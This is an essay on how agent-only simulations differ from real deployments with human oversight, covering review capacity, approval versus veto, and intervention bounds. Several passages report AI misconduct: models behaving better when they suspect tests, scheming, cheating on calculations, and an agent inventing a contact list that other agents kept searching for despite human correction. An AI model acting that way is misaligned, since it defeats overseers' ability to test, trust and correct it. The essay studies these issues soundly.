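# When AI Agents Interact Too Fast for Human Review: What Agent-Only Simulations Can Show

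## What an agent-only simulation leaves out

An agent-only simulation is an experiment in which many AI agents interact with one another without any user, operator or reviewer taking part. Researchers use these experiments to learn how agents behave when they trade, negotiate or post among themselves, preferably before the agents handle real money. The usual objection is that in real use, people write the agents' instructions, approve some of their actions and sometimes switch them off. The strength of this objection depends on what those people do and when they do it.

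### How such a simulation runs

An agent is a language model set up to take actions (send messages, run commands, buy, post) towards a goal over many steps. A language model on its own only continues a text, so engineers wrap it in a second program, which van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) call the harness in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. The harness builds the prompt, reads the model's answer, runs any tool the answer names, saves the result and prompts the model again with the result added. No human has to act between rounds. The person or firm that configures an agent and is responsible for it is its operator, often called its "owner" on social platforms.

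Suppose one operator wants to sell a used camera and another wants to buy one. The selling agent has instructions to get as much as it can and to refuse anything under $150. The buying agent may spend up to $200. At three in the morning, while both operators are asleep, the two agents exchange half a dozen messages on a marketplace and settle on $170 within a few seconds.

A researcher needs very little to reproduce this. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, built nearly the same pair of agents. Each agent's prompt contains some background, a goal, a constraint and a few rules of conduct. Both agents know the retail price, but only the seller's prompt gives the wholesale cost, and only the buyer's gives the budget. The buyer speaks first, and the two take turns. After each round, a separate model extracts the latest price from the conversation and judges whether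 the buyer has accepted, walked away or is still bargaining. If thirty rounds pass without a deal, the program records a rejection. Only the budget in the buyer's prompt represents the user whose money is at stake.

Larger populations need more machinery. Agents that meet repeatedly need a memory, for one thing. An influential design comes from Generative Agents, an early simulated town. As *The Energy Society* (2026) describes it, the program stores each agent's experiences as plain sentences, retrieves the ones that bear on the present moment and condenses them into broader reflections, which then feed into the agent's plans. Someone must also decide who acts when, and what the world does in response. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, write the whole thing down as one repeating step. At time $t$:

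1. A visibility rule determines what each agent $i$ observes, $o_t^i$.
2. A scheduler picks the agents that may act now.
3. Each of those agents draws an action from its model, $a_t^i \sim P_i(\cdot \mid o_t^i, m_t^i; \ell_i)$. Here $m_t^i$ is the agent's memory and current beliefs, and $\ell_i$ is its configuration: the model version, the prompt template, the tools it may use.
4. The program updates each agent's memory.
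5. The environment turns all the actions together into the next state of the world, $(e_{t+1}, g_{t+1}) \sim \mathrm{Tr}(\cdot \mid e_t, g_t, c_t, a_t^{1:N})$, with $e$ for rules and resources, $g$ for the network of who is connected to whom, and $c$ for outside events.

In the camera sale, the environment is the marketplace, which delivers the messages and transfers the money. The scheduler, which sets the order in which agents act, is easy to overlook. Many simulations run their agents one after another in a fixed loop, whereas real activity overlaps. Li and Tao argue that changing the order alone can change what the population ends up doing.

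### Standing in for people, or for other agents

Most of the literature on these simulations concerns agents that stand in for people. Researchers give each agent a persona, such as a voter, patient or shopper, and treat the result as a forecast of human behavior. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), for example, tested how well simulated customers could replace human testers of Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant. Researchers dispute whether this approach works. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) cites repeated findings that language-model agents vary much less than human populations do, so claims about precise frequencies may be wrong even when the average looks right. Li and Tao add that an agent can produce a convincing transcript through the wrong decision process.

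Other simulations use AI agents to represent AI agents rather than people. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulates a market with up to 100 assistant agents that buy for customers and up to 300 service agents that sell for businesses. The agents can search, send and receive messages, propose orders and pay. The buying agent in the experiment can be the same model, with much the same prompt, as a buying agent that a company sells, so it mostly doesn't matter whether the agents behave like human shoppers.

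Li and Tao wrote about simulated human societies, but one of their complaints also applies to agent-only simulations: collective outcomes depend on rules, rankings, incentives and enforcement as well as on what the agents write to each other. A deployed agent's surroundings also include its operator. In *Magentic Marketplace*, each customer is a synthetic record with a few wanted dishes, target prices, one or two amenities and a one-sentence request. One of them, Alice Babel, asks for crispy flautas somewhere with outdoor seating and live music, and does nothing after that. The models showed a severe bias towards the first proposal they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. A human customer who saw three offers side by side might have chosen differently, but the experiment has no one in that role. Bansal and colleagues list the supervision and overriding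 of agents among the questions for later research.

### Where people enter a real deployment

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) rightly objects to the way the phrase "human in the loop" suggests that a person is either there or not. A person may set a goal, approve a plan, confirm a transaction, watch a stream of activity, interrupt the agent, inspect the finished product or investigate an accident. These roles differ in what the person can see and in how much time and effort they require. Someone who approves a plan, for instance, cannot catch a wrong value in a command that the agent issues twenty steps later.

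For the camera sale the possibilities come down to six.

| Point of entry | In the camera sale | In an agent-only simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Writing instructions | The buyer types "a used camera, up to $200" before going to bed | Present, but the researcher writes them |
| Prompting during the run | The buyer adds "ask whether the lens has scratches" | Absent |
| Approving actions | The agent waits for a yes before it pays | Absent |
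| Interrupting | The buyer sees the talks going badly and stops them | Absent |
| Setting limits | The payment service refuses any sum over $200 | Present only if the researcher builds it in |
| Reviewing and redesigning | Next morning the buyer reads the log and lowers the ceiling | Absent within a run |

Agent-only simulations preserve people's instructions to agents better than other kinds of human involvement, and some study those instructions closely. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tests which of a firm's choices affect the outcome when an agent bargains for it, varying the strength of the model, the provider and the wording of the prompt. The main block alone comprises 2,160 negotiations. The firm makes all three choices before the first offer and has no say after that.

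Zhu and colleagues meant the buyer's budget to represent an account balance or a spending cap, but they wrote it into the prompt, and some of their buying agents (models from 2025 and earlier) agreed to prices above it. A payment system that enforced the limit would have declined those purchases. The simulation therefore measures how well agents obey a spending instruction, and is weaker evidence of how often a buyer with a hard cap would lose money.

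The reason review and redesign drop out also affects the two points that seem to survive. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) count rules set in advance as a form of human control only if someone can observe how the system behaves and revise them; otherwise, the rules are just design. An agent-only simulation keeps the operator's instructions but has no operator who can revise them, so the instructions fail that test. A researcher can change the prompt and run the simulation again, but that only compares two experiments, neither of which includes an operator who learns from what the agents do and then changes their instructions.

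Li and Tao's notation shows the same gap. The configuration $\ell_i$ has no time index, so it is fixed for the whole run. Outside events $c_t$ change over time, but the simulator takes the entire series as given from the start. Neither symbol can represent a person who reads what the agents did at step 40 and reacts at step 41. A researcher could include such a person by adding a participant or by writing the person's reactions into the environment's transition rule, but the simulation would then no longer be agent-only.

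### In the loop, on the loop, and in name only

The literature on oversight distinguishes a human in the loop, who approves each action, from a human on the loop, who watches and can interrupt. Baum and Laux define the difference by what happens if the person does nothing. With a human in the loop, the process produces no output until the person contributes, so the person is a gate. With a human on the loop, the process runs to its end by default, and the person is a switch that can redirect it. Older scales of automation put a computer that acts once somebody approves (a gate) next to one that gives somebody a short time to veto (a switch), as if the second were only slightly more automatic.

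When the buyer is asleep, requiring approval leads to a different outcome than allowing a veto. If the buying agent needs approval before it pays, there is no sale at three in the morning, and the camera may have gone to someone else by breakfast. If the agent pays unless the buyer objects within a minute, the sale goes through at $170, exactly as it would with no buyer at all. A simulation without people therefore reproduces the outcome under the veto rule but not under the approval rule.

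A claim that a product has "a human in the loop" can mean several things. At a London conference in September 2026, by Mondaq's account, the McKinsey consultant Sagar Shah used the phrase for a person who works alongside the agent and can redirect it. He reserved "human in command" for cases where the agent needs a person's sign-off before it commits to anything. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses "in the loop" more broadly, for people who give feedback, check outputs, make decisions or label data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adds "over the loop", for someone who sets objectives and looks at aggregate performance. When a company describes its oversight, it is useful to find out whether the agent stops and waits for a person's approval.

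Timing matters on the loop as well. Baum and Laux distinguish watching in real time from periodic review of logs and from rules fixed beforehand. Only the real-time watcher can alter the particular decision in progress. The person who reads the log next morning can alter the next sale, and the person who sets a ceiling the night before shapes every sale without touching any single one. (If the marketplace holds all deals until a morning review, that reviewer counts as a real-time watcher with a delay, since the money has not yet moved.)

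In nominal oversight, a person is formally responsible for checking agents but almost never changes what they do. This can happen at a gate as easily as at a switch. Someone who must click "approve" for every purchase, and clicks without looking, is in the loop on any definition. But Baum and Laux deny that this person oversees anything, and *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows them. Mitchell and colleagues make the general point that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable.

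However, a low count of interventions is weak evidence that oversight is nominal. An alert watcher who finds nothing to correct leaves the same log as one who has dozed off. As Baum and Laux put it in more technical terms, the difference is what would have happened to a bad decision, and a log of good decisions can't show that.

Something close to the camera sale has taken place with real goods. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), the company's model Claude interviewed 69 employees, for less than ten minutes each, about what they would sell and what they would like to buy. The answers became the instructions for their agents, which then bargained in a Slack channel without consulting the employees or asking them to approve the deals. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in the goods and swapped them. Anthropic adds in a footnote that it does not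 think agents should work this way in the real world. The company ran four copies of the market at once and honoured the deals of only one. Another copy used the same model throughout, so it differed from the real market mainly in that no goods would change hands afterwards.

An agent-only simulation of that market would have left out very little, because the agents were already trading without people. One participant found that his agent had bought him the same snowboard he already owned, and Anthropic concedes that a human buyer probably would not have done that. Asking him to approve the purchase before payment would very likely have stopped it. The effect of asking for approval on the other 185 deals is much harder to guess. Participants rated their deals as fair on the whole, which suggests that they would have approved most of them. But rating a finished deal is easier than approving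 a pending one, and a refusal early in the week would have changed the goods and budgets available to everybody else. Leaving people out of a simulation may well be harmless in some markets and ruin the result in others, and a researcher can't tell which from the mere fact that people take part in the real market.

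## Why leaving people out might not matter

If people hardly ever change what the agents do, a simulation loses little by leaving them out. Defenders of agent-only simulations can make this reply wherever agents trade, negotiate or post faster than anyone can check. Researchers usually assert one piece of it and leave the rest unstated. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026), for example, describes Moltbook, a social platform for agents, as having no human users in the interaction loop. The full argument, which is a reconstruction, has four premises:

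1. During a run, people can change the outcome only through effective interventions, meaning acts that make an agent's next action differ from what it would have been.
2. In some deployments, effective interventions are very rare.
3. The simulation uses the same models, the same instructions and the same environment as the deployment.
4. The agents act the same way whether or not a person might be looking.

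If all four hold, the simulation should produce nearly the same outcomes as the deployment, about equally often.

Premise 1 does not cover instructions and spending limits, because people set them before the run and the simulation has to copy them. The premise fails when agents have to wait for people. For example, a camera buyer might take forty minutes to approve exactly what his agent proposed. He has not intervened in the sense above, but the camera may be gone by then.

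Premise 2 needs a number, because "very rare" can mean rare per action or rare per run.

### How rare is rare enough

Cryptographers often compare two processes that run identically unless a particular event occurs. In *Sequences of Games*, a tutorial on security proofs, Shoup (2004) states the rule they use and names it the Difference Lemma. He calls it "completely trivial", and it applies equally well to agents and their operators.

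Imagine running the deployment and the simulation side by side with the same random draws, so that a model that reads the same text writes the same reply in both. If the two are alike in everything except human intervention, they stay identical until somebody steps in. Let $F$ be the event that at least one effective intervention occurs during the run. (In the simulation, $F$ marks the runs in which somebody would have stepped in.) Let $A$ be any outcome, such as a price crash. Runs without an intervention end the same way on both sides, so they cancel out of the difference:

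$$\Pr_{\text{dep}}[A] - \Pr_{\text{sim}}[A] = \Pr_{\text{dep}}[A \wedge F] - \Pr_{\text{sim}}[A \wedge F]$$

Both terms on the right lie between 0 and $\Pr[F]$, so they can't be further apart than that:

$$\left|\Pr_{\text{dep}}[A] - \Pr_{\text{sim}}[A]\right| \le \Pr[F]$$

Now suppose that each action has the same chance $p$ of drawing an effective intervention, independently of the others. The chance that nobody intervenes in $n$ actions is $(1-p)^n$, which gives

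$$\Pr[F] = 1 - (1-p)^n$$

If $p = 0.0001$, there is one effective intervention per 10,000 actions on average. The camera sale took about six messages, so the chance that a person changed it would be about 0.06%, and a simulation of that sale can leave people out. Over 1,000 actions, the chance rises to about 10%. Over 10,000 actions, or roughly 1,700 camera sales, it reaches 63%. So interventions too rare to matter for a single sale can still change what happens in a whole market.

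Interventions need not change the result much, though. The bound is only a maximum, and it is the same whether an operator corrects one typo or shuts everything down. It is especially loose for averages, such as the harm rate, the share of actions that do damage. If each intervention alters only the next twenty actions, after which the two runs match again, the expected harm rates can differ by at most $20p$, or 0.2 percentage points, however long the run. If an intervention alters everything after it, the maximum difference grows with the length of the run, but more slowly than the maximum for a single outcome.

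| Actions in the run ($p = 0.0001$) | Largest possible gap in the probability of any outcome | Largest gap in the harm rate, lasting effects | Largest gap in the harm rate, effects over 20 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 points | 5 points | 0.2 points |
| 10,000 | 63 points | 37 points | 0.2 points |
| 100,000 | almost 100 points | 90 points | 0.2 points |

A simulation's usefulness therefore depends heavily on what the researcher wants to learn. It may estimate how often agents overpay and still be useless for predicting whether a particular market will collapse in its third week.

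The bound is less useful for rare disasters, even in short runs. If 2% of simulated runs end with an empty account and somebody intervenes in 10% of real runs, the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 12%. People who watch for disasters tend to intervene in the runs that are heading for one, so the simulated rate could be many times too high even though interventions are uncommon.

The formula also assumes that interventions are spread evenly across runs, which they probably aren't. Suppose each run has its own operator, and 99 operators in 100 never look while the other changes one action in every 100. The average is still 0.0001 interventions per action, but at most 1% of runs can contain an intervention, however long they are. For runs of 10,000 actions, the formula gives 63%. Approval statistics pooled across many operators don't show this difference.

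All of this concerns a simulation that matches its deployment perfectly apart from the people. For an imperfect match, Shoup's method is to change one thing at a time and add up the differences. Here the useful halfway point is the real deployment with its people removed. If $\delta$ is the gap between that stripped-down deployment and the simulation, then

$$\left|\Pr_{\text{dep}}[A] - \Pr_{\text{sim}}[A]\right| \le \Pr[F] + \delta$$

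Nothing in the lemma limits $\delta$. Its size depends on premises 3 and 4, and those are empirical.

### The same models and the same instructions

Li and Tao argue, on two main grounds, that agents alone are not enough for social simulation. One is that an agent can produce a convincing transcript without making decisions as a person would. Developers train and test role-playing agents for staying in character and giving sensible reasons, but a researcher who wants to forecast human behavior needs agents whose decisions respond to incentives and constraints as people's do.

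In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated a large human experiment on cooperation with language models in place of the people. In each round, every agent in a network chose whether to cooperate with its neighbors or defect. Two cooperators earned 7 points each, and a defector earned 10 from a cooperating neighbor, who got nothing. The best-matching model, a version of Llama 4, reproduced the early fall in cooperation and its later stabilization, but its agents differed from one another far less than the humans did. On a grid-shaped network, the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 0.069 for the agents and 0.170 for the humans.

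The narrow spread is a failure for anyone who wants to learn about people, but it may be accurate for a researcher studying a deployment of Llama 4 agents. The role-play objection doesn't apply when agents simulate agents, and Li and Tao don't claim that it does, since they limit their paper to agents used as proxies for human individuals. The objection applies again only where the simulation also makes up the humans' side, such as the requests customers give their shopping agents.

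A simulation without people still needs the right agents. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues ran nine open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) under identical payoffs on an identical network of 625 places, and got markedly different levels of cooperation. Even modified versions of the same base model diverged from the originals. A laboratory that replaces an expensive commercial model with a cheap one is therefore simulating a different deployment. So is a laboratory that uses identical agents to represent a market where every operator picks its own supplier.

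Instructions are harder to copy than they seem, because details of a prompt that nobody thinks of as instructions can change how a model behaves. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, had twelve open-weight models play five economic and social games, then changed the set-up one detail at a time. Presenting the same information differently changed behavior in only 8 of 71 comparisons, but reversing the order of two listed actions cut one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Changes to the content, such as a moral framing or a shorter memory, affected behavior in 56 of 111 comparisons.

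One of Bin Tareaf's games bears directly on agents that belong to different operators. Twenty-four agents met in random pairs and tried to settle on a common name from a list of ten. They seemed to converge with hardly any negotiation. When he gave each agent the list in its own random order, agreement took one and a half to two and a half times as long in seven of eight models and stopped being reliable in the eighth. Seeing the names in the same order had helped the agents agree. Agents configured by separate firms will seldom have this kind of accidental similarity, but simulated agents usually do, because a single script writes all their prompts. These were small models that fit on a consumer graphics card. Stronger ones may be steadier, but researchers can't assume so without testing them.

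Simulated agents also tend to get richer instructions than real ones. *Form Without Function* (2026), another study of Moltbook, reports that agents on the live platform follow a minimal loop of instructions and keep no memory between sessions, whereas agents in simulated towns have goals, memory and a social context. A simulation built like those towns would probably overstate how much social life to expect on Moltbook.

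### The same environment

Li and Tao's other objection, that collective outcomes depend on the environment as well as on messages, still applies when the subjects being simulated are agents rather than people. They argue that the same population can behave quite differently under another recommendation algorithm, pricing mechanism or moderation policy, even if nobody's preferences change. They also reject the view that sufficiently faithful individuals are enough to produce a faithful society, because highly consistent agents in an unrealistic environment can produce a result that is coherent inside the simulation but implausible outside it. Simulating agents with agents is the purest test of whether faithful individuals are enough, because the simulated individual can be an exact copy of the real one.

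In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) ran something close to that test. Four buying agents valued a good at 100, 90, 70 and 50, and four selling agents had costs of 30, 45, 65 and 85. Each could trade one unit per period and knew only its own value or cost and the public history of the market. The best possible result was three trades with a total gain of 120, made up of 70 from the buyer with the highest value and the seller with the lowest cost, 45 from the next pair and 5 from the third. Chupilkin changed only the rules of exchange. He used four models from 2025 (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and ran ten markets of five periods for each combination of model and rule, 1,000 market periods in all.

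| Rule of exchange | How a trade comes about | Share of possible gains achieved | Trades per period (best: 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call market | Everyone submits a sealed price, and a program matches the highest bids with the lowest asks | 88.6% | 2.55 |
| Continuous double auction | Agents arrive in random order and accept a standing offer, post one or pass | 71.5% | 2.42 |
| Posted offer | Sellers post fixed prices, and each buyer picks one or passes | 66.5% | 1.52 |
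| Posted bid | Buyers post fixed prices, and each seller picks one or passes | 66.2% | 1.41 |
| Bilateral bargaining | Random pairs form, each side names one price, and they trade if the prices overlap | 56.4% | 1.91 |

The division of the gains also changed. Buyers took 83.7% of the gains when sellers posted the prices and 14.3% when buyers posted them. The side that named the price was apparently too generous. A researcher who had tried only one of these rules might have concluded that language models favor buyers or that they favor sellers, depending on the rule.

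Part of the loss in bilateral bargaining comes from random pairing, which can match a buyer willing to pay a lot with a high-cost seller. But with Chupilkin's values and costs, the market would still average about 84% of the possible gains if every pair that could gain from trading did so. The agents reached 56.4%, so most of the shortfall came from how they bargained under that rule. Models also reacted differently to the same rule. Gemini achieved 100% in the call market and 35.2% in the double auction, while Claude Sonnet achieved 81.4% in the double auction and 33.2% in bilateral bargaining. Simulating the right model in a roughly similar market is therefore not enough, because the error depends on the combination of model and market rule.

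The intervention bound applies to any score between 0 and 1, not only to probabilities, so it can be compared with these figures. If somebody intervenes in 10% of runs, leaving people out can shift a market's average efficiency by at most 10 points. Replacing a call market with bilateral bargaining shifted it by 32 points. The experiment is small, with one set of values and sparse prompts, and newer models may bargain better. Still, guessing at the exchange rule may well be a bigger source of error than leaving people out.

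Timing is also part of the environment. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (2026) examines what happens when several agents make valid requests for something only one can have. If the program grants requests in the order replies arrive, that order can change who gets access and how far each agent progresses, even when the agents' intentions stay the same. If it rejects all conflicting requests, order no longer matters, but useful activity may stop. In a fast market, milliseconds of network delay settle such conflicts, but few simulations model that delay. Under *ODD+LLM* (2026), a proposed reporting standard for simulations with language models, researchers would at least state how long a step lasts, who acts when, and in what order within the step.

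Li and Tao also point to the starting conditions. Researchers commonly introduce a new rule or a piece of news by writing it into every agent's prompt, which assumes that every agent knows about information as soon as it exists. Deployed agents, like people, can miss information. A notice on a marketplace affects only the agents whose software happens to fetch it. The size of the simulation also matters, because a few influential accounts can set off a cascade in a large network, and a simulation with a few hundred agents may contain none of them.

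Some researchers worry that specifying the environment brings back the rigid assumptions of older, rule-based models. Li and Tao answer that the assumptions are there anyway, hidden in prompts and schedules where nobody can inspect them. For software agents, researchers at the firm that owns the marketplace have a better answer, because a trading agent's environment is largely a program and they can run the same program in a test. Outsiders have to rebuild it from its visible behavior.

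Even AI developers can mispredict how their own models will behave. OpenAI is one of the few to have predicted behavior from a simulated deployment and then checked the predictions against the real one. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an older model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted twenty kinds of misbehavior. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they later observed. Their worst miss for GPT-5.4 was on a form of cheating they call calculator hacking, for which they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2.

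To find the source of the error, they ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations from its own deployment, so that only the technical environment differed from real use. That mismatch, which included poor imitations of tools, accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The test used chats with human users, simulated one reply at a time, so it isn't direct evidence about markets of agents. But a population of agents has more tools and more steps in which a small mismatch can grow, so the environment probably matters at least as much there.

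### Agents that know someone might look

A reviewer who never intervenes can still change a run if the agents know about the reviewer. The intervention bound doesn't capture this effect, because the difference is there from the first message. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, looked for such an effect in 100 debates among four GPT-5.2 agents on whether AI is conscious. Only a notice in the prompt varied. Some agents read that human researchers were monitoring and evaluating them, some that an automated auditor was, some that nobody was, and some that researchers were the intended audience but were not monitoring the debate.

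The main measure was the change, from the first round to the last, in the variety of the agents' vocabulary (different words as a share of all words). Variety rose by 24.9% and 24.2% in the two versions with human monitoring, by 22.2% with the automated auditor, and by 17.7% with an audience that wasn't monitoring. The audience notice also produced longer messages. The vocabulary effect is modest, and the experiment measured only style, so it doesn't show whether an agent that expects a reader also cheats less. This part of the problem is easy to fix by mentioning human review in the simulated agents' prompts if the deployed agents' prompts mention it.

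Agents that notice the experiment are a harder problem. Researchers still watch a simulation that has no people in it, and the agents may behave as if they are being watched. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence that models recognize tests. Anthropic found internal signs of recognition on about 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark and 16% of those in a test of destructive coding, compared with under 1% of real conversations. OpenAI and Apollo Research found that covert misbehavior increased when they suppressed a model's reasoning about its own situation, so recognizing a test seems to be at least part of the reason models behave well.

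Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential of a behavior as $P_T - P_D$, its rate in test-like settings minus its rate in settings that resemble ordinary use. In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the differential is minus 20 points, so it schemes 25% of the time in use and exceeds a 10% limit that it seemed to meet. They also prove that the differential cannot be calculated from an average score. For example, a model that always misbehaves in tests and never in use has the same average as one that misbehaves half the time in both.

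A model's suspicion that it is in a simulation or a test can skew results in either direction. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) points out that a model may misbehave more than it would in a real setting if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, and less if it suspects a test of its conduct. *SayDo* (2026) finds that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes in its simulated robot tasks, although DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. In one episode, a model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation, considered refusing to pour a liquid, guessed that it was probably expected to pour, and did so.

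Because Williams and colleagues started from real conversations, their model showed signs of suspecting a test about as rarely as it did in actual use. A researcher could likewise start a simulated market from real message logs. After the opening, though, the simulated agents write everything the others read, and an unrealistic message early on stays in the conversation for the rest of the run.

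## When people cannot keep up with the volume or the speed

The claim that people rarely change what agents do usually rests on "machine speed", a phrase that covers two problems. There may be too many actions for the available people to examine, or too little time to react to any one of them. Hiring more reviewers helps with the first problem but does little for the second. In SiliconANGLE's *Human-in-the-loop has hit the wall. It's time for AI to oversee AI* (2026), Emre Kazim, co-chief executive of Holistic AI, which sells AI governance, treats them as one problem. He writes that AI systems make millions of decisions per second, so people can't supervise each one, and that failures spread before anyone notices. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) distinguishes them, noting that more autonomy can shorten the time available to intervene and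 can also increase the number of agents one person has to watch.

### More actions than people can examine

Suppose that agents take $L$ actions per hour and that a share $r$ of them goes to human review. There are $k$ reviewers, and each can properly examine $m$ actions per hour. The reviewers keep up only if

$$Lr < km$$

If 1,000 agents each take 60 actions an hour, they take 60,000 in total. A reviewer who needs 30 seconds per action can review 120 an hour, so reviewing everything would require 500 people, even if they took no breaks and the actions arrived at a steady rate. Five people could review 600 actions an hour, or 1%.

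When more than that arrives, a backlog builds up. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *AI Space Physics*, track it from one period to the next as

$$B_{t+1} = \max(0,\; B_t + A_t - R)$$

where $B_t$ is the backlog, $A_t$ the number of new items and $R$ the number that reviewers can handle. If the firm sends 2% of actions to its five reviewers, 1,200 arrive each hour and 600 leave. After eight hours, 4,800 actions are waiting, and the last of them will wait another eight hours.

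For a queue that stays bounded, Little's law gives the average wait as the average backlog divided by throughput. With 49 actions waiting on average and 594 leaving per hour, the average wait is about five minutes. The law holds for any pattern of arrivals and any order of review.

A team can have a five-minute wait even though it is keeping up, because actions arrive in bunches. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula for the average wait to human review of AI output:

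$$W = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{1+c^2}{2} \cdot s$$

Here $\rho = Lr/km$ is the share of capacity in use, and $s$ is the average time the team takes per action. The model treats the team as one fast reviewer, so five people who take 30 seconds each become one who takes six seconds. The term $c$ measures how much review times vary (their standard deviation divided by their mean) and is zero if every review takes the same time.

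| Actions sent to five reviewers per hour | Capacity in use | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 50% | 3 seconds |
| 540 | 90% | 27 seconds |
| 594 | 99% | 5 minutes |
| 600 or more | 100% or more | Grows without limit |

Going from 540 to 594 actions is an increase of 10%, and it makes the wait eleven times as long.

Bartolucci and Vivo are mainly concerned with work that returns to the reviewers, who often have to repair the damage when a bad action slips through. Suppose 2% of reviewed actions later need ten minutes of repair each. The average human time per action rises from 30 to 42 seconds, and the five reviewers' capacity falls from 600 actions an hour to about 430. A team that was keeping up with 540 actions an hour now falls steadily behind.

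Growth in demand has a similar effect. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes that an institution fix the total hours its reviewers spend in each period, say 100 a week, and admit only as much work as fits. If demand grows at a steady rate while review hours stay fixed, the share of work that reviewers can examine shrinks toward zero at the same rate. Five reviewers who can examine 1% of the actions of 1,000 agents can examine only 0.1% of the actions of 10,000.

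The backlog can grow endlessly only if agents keep acting while their earlier actions wait for review. If each agent has to stop for an answer, the backlog can't exceed the number of agents, and the agents slow down to the reviewers' pace. With five reviewers and every action needing approval, each of the 1,000 agents would act about once every 100 minutes rather than once a minute. A simulation without people would then run a hundred times too fast relative to the outside world, even if the reviewers approved every request.

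Firms may not accept that delay. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) argues that when decisions far outnumber what people can verify, and the organization favors output over careful checking, approval becomes a ritual. The paper limits this claim to decisions that are costly or hard to reverse, such as payments and software releases. Romanchuk and Bondar describe the change as a sudden switch at some ratio of decisions to verification capacity, but they don't measure that ratio and say the argument holds without it. The argument shows that enough volume would make approval meaningless, but it gives no way to tell whether a particular firm has reached that volume.

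### Less time than people need

The other comparison is between a person's reaction time and the time until the harm becomes irreversible. Reaction time runs from the start of a problem until someone has noticed it, decided what to do and done it. If a fault doubles every $d$ minutes and the reaction takes $T$ minutes, the fault grows by a factor of $2^{T/d}$. If it doubles every minute and the reaction takes ten minutes, it grows by a factor of 1,024. At that rate, an initial $5 loss from a pricing error would grow to about $5,000 before someone stopped it, compared with $160 if they had reacted in five minutes.

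Twenty more reviewers wouldn't help here unless one of them noticed the failure sooner. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* cites older research finding that people who only monitor a system detect failures later and need time to work out its state before they can act.

How much time people have depends on whether someone can undo the damage. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, point out that once an agent has made a binding commitment to another organization, its own organization can't reverse it alone. It has to ask for cooperation, start a dispute or take legal action, all of which happen at human speed. A mistake in an internal draft may stay reversible for weeks, but in the camera sale between two agents, the buyer could lose the ability to reverse the deal within seconds.

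Requiring approval for an action, unlike a right to veto it, solves the time problem for that action. But too much volume can create a time problem where there was none. If an alert about the pricing error waits in a queue for five minutes, the error grows 32-fold before anyone reads the alert.

### Where volume and speed come apart

| Actions and harm | Example | More reviewers | Approval before each action |
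|---|---|---|---|
| Many actions, slow harm | Agents copy data from thousands of insurance forms, and staff can correct errors until the firm pays the claims | Help | Causes long queues |
| Few actions, fast harm | An agent makes one large bank transfer a month | Hardly help | Works well |
| Many actions, fast harm | Programs bid in advertising auctions that clear in milliseconds | Hardly help | Impractical |
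| Few actions, slow harm | A handful of agents spend weeks organizing an event | Unnecessary | Easy to arrange |

Leaving people out of a simulation is easiest to justify for cases like the advertising auctions, where nobody can examine most bids or stop one in progress. Reid and colleagues note, however, that the major advertising platforms do not yet use language-model agents for these auctions. The case is much weaker for the insurance forms, because a clerk who reads a small sample on Tuesday can discover that the agents misread dates and correct Monday's work before the errors do any harm. Machine speed is no reason to leave out the person who approves the monthly transfer.

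Even with enough time and few enough actions to review, people may have no effect on what agents do. Reid and colleagues describe an episode from mid-2025 in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a chat and a file system. Four agents were organizing an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. Another created an empty file with the list's name, and agents that came across the file took it as proof that the list existed. They searched for four days. People kept up easily and repeatedly told them there was no list, but the agents continued until a person ended the search, and each lost more than eight hours of work.

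### Counting load for each responsible person

A platform's total number of actions is a poor measure of whether people can keep up. Imagine two marketplaces, each with 60,000 actions an hour. In the first, 1,000 owners have one agent each, and every owner could examine each hour's 60 actions in half an hour. In the second, one firm runs all 1,000 agents and employs five reviewers, who can examine only 1% of the actions.

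The average number of agents per responsible party can mislead in the same way. If 500 owners have one agent each and a single firm has the other 500, the average is about two, but the firm produces half of all actions and would need 250 reviewers to examine its share.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that the speed and volume of agents' actions already strain legal accountability when one person oversees one agent, and that the problem becomes acute when one or a few people are responsible for many. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) borrows the term "span of control" from management research for the number of agents an expert can oversee without excessive fatigue or too many errors. That number depends on the goal and the domain.

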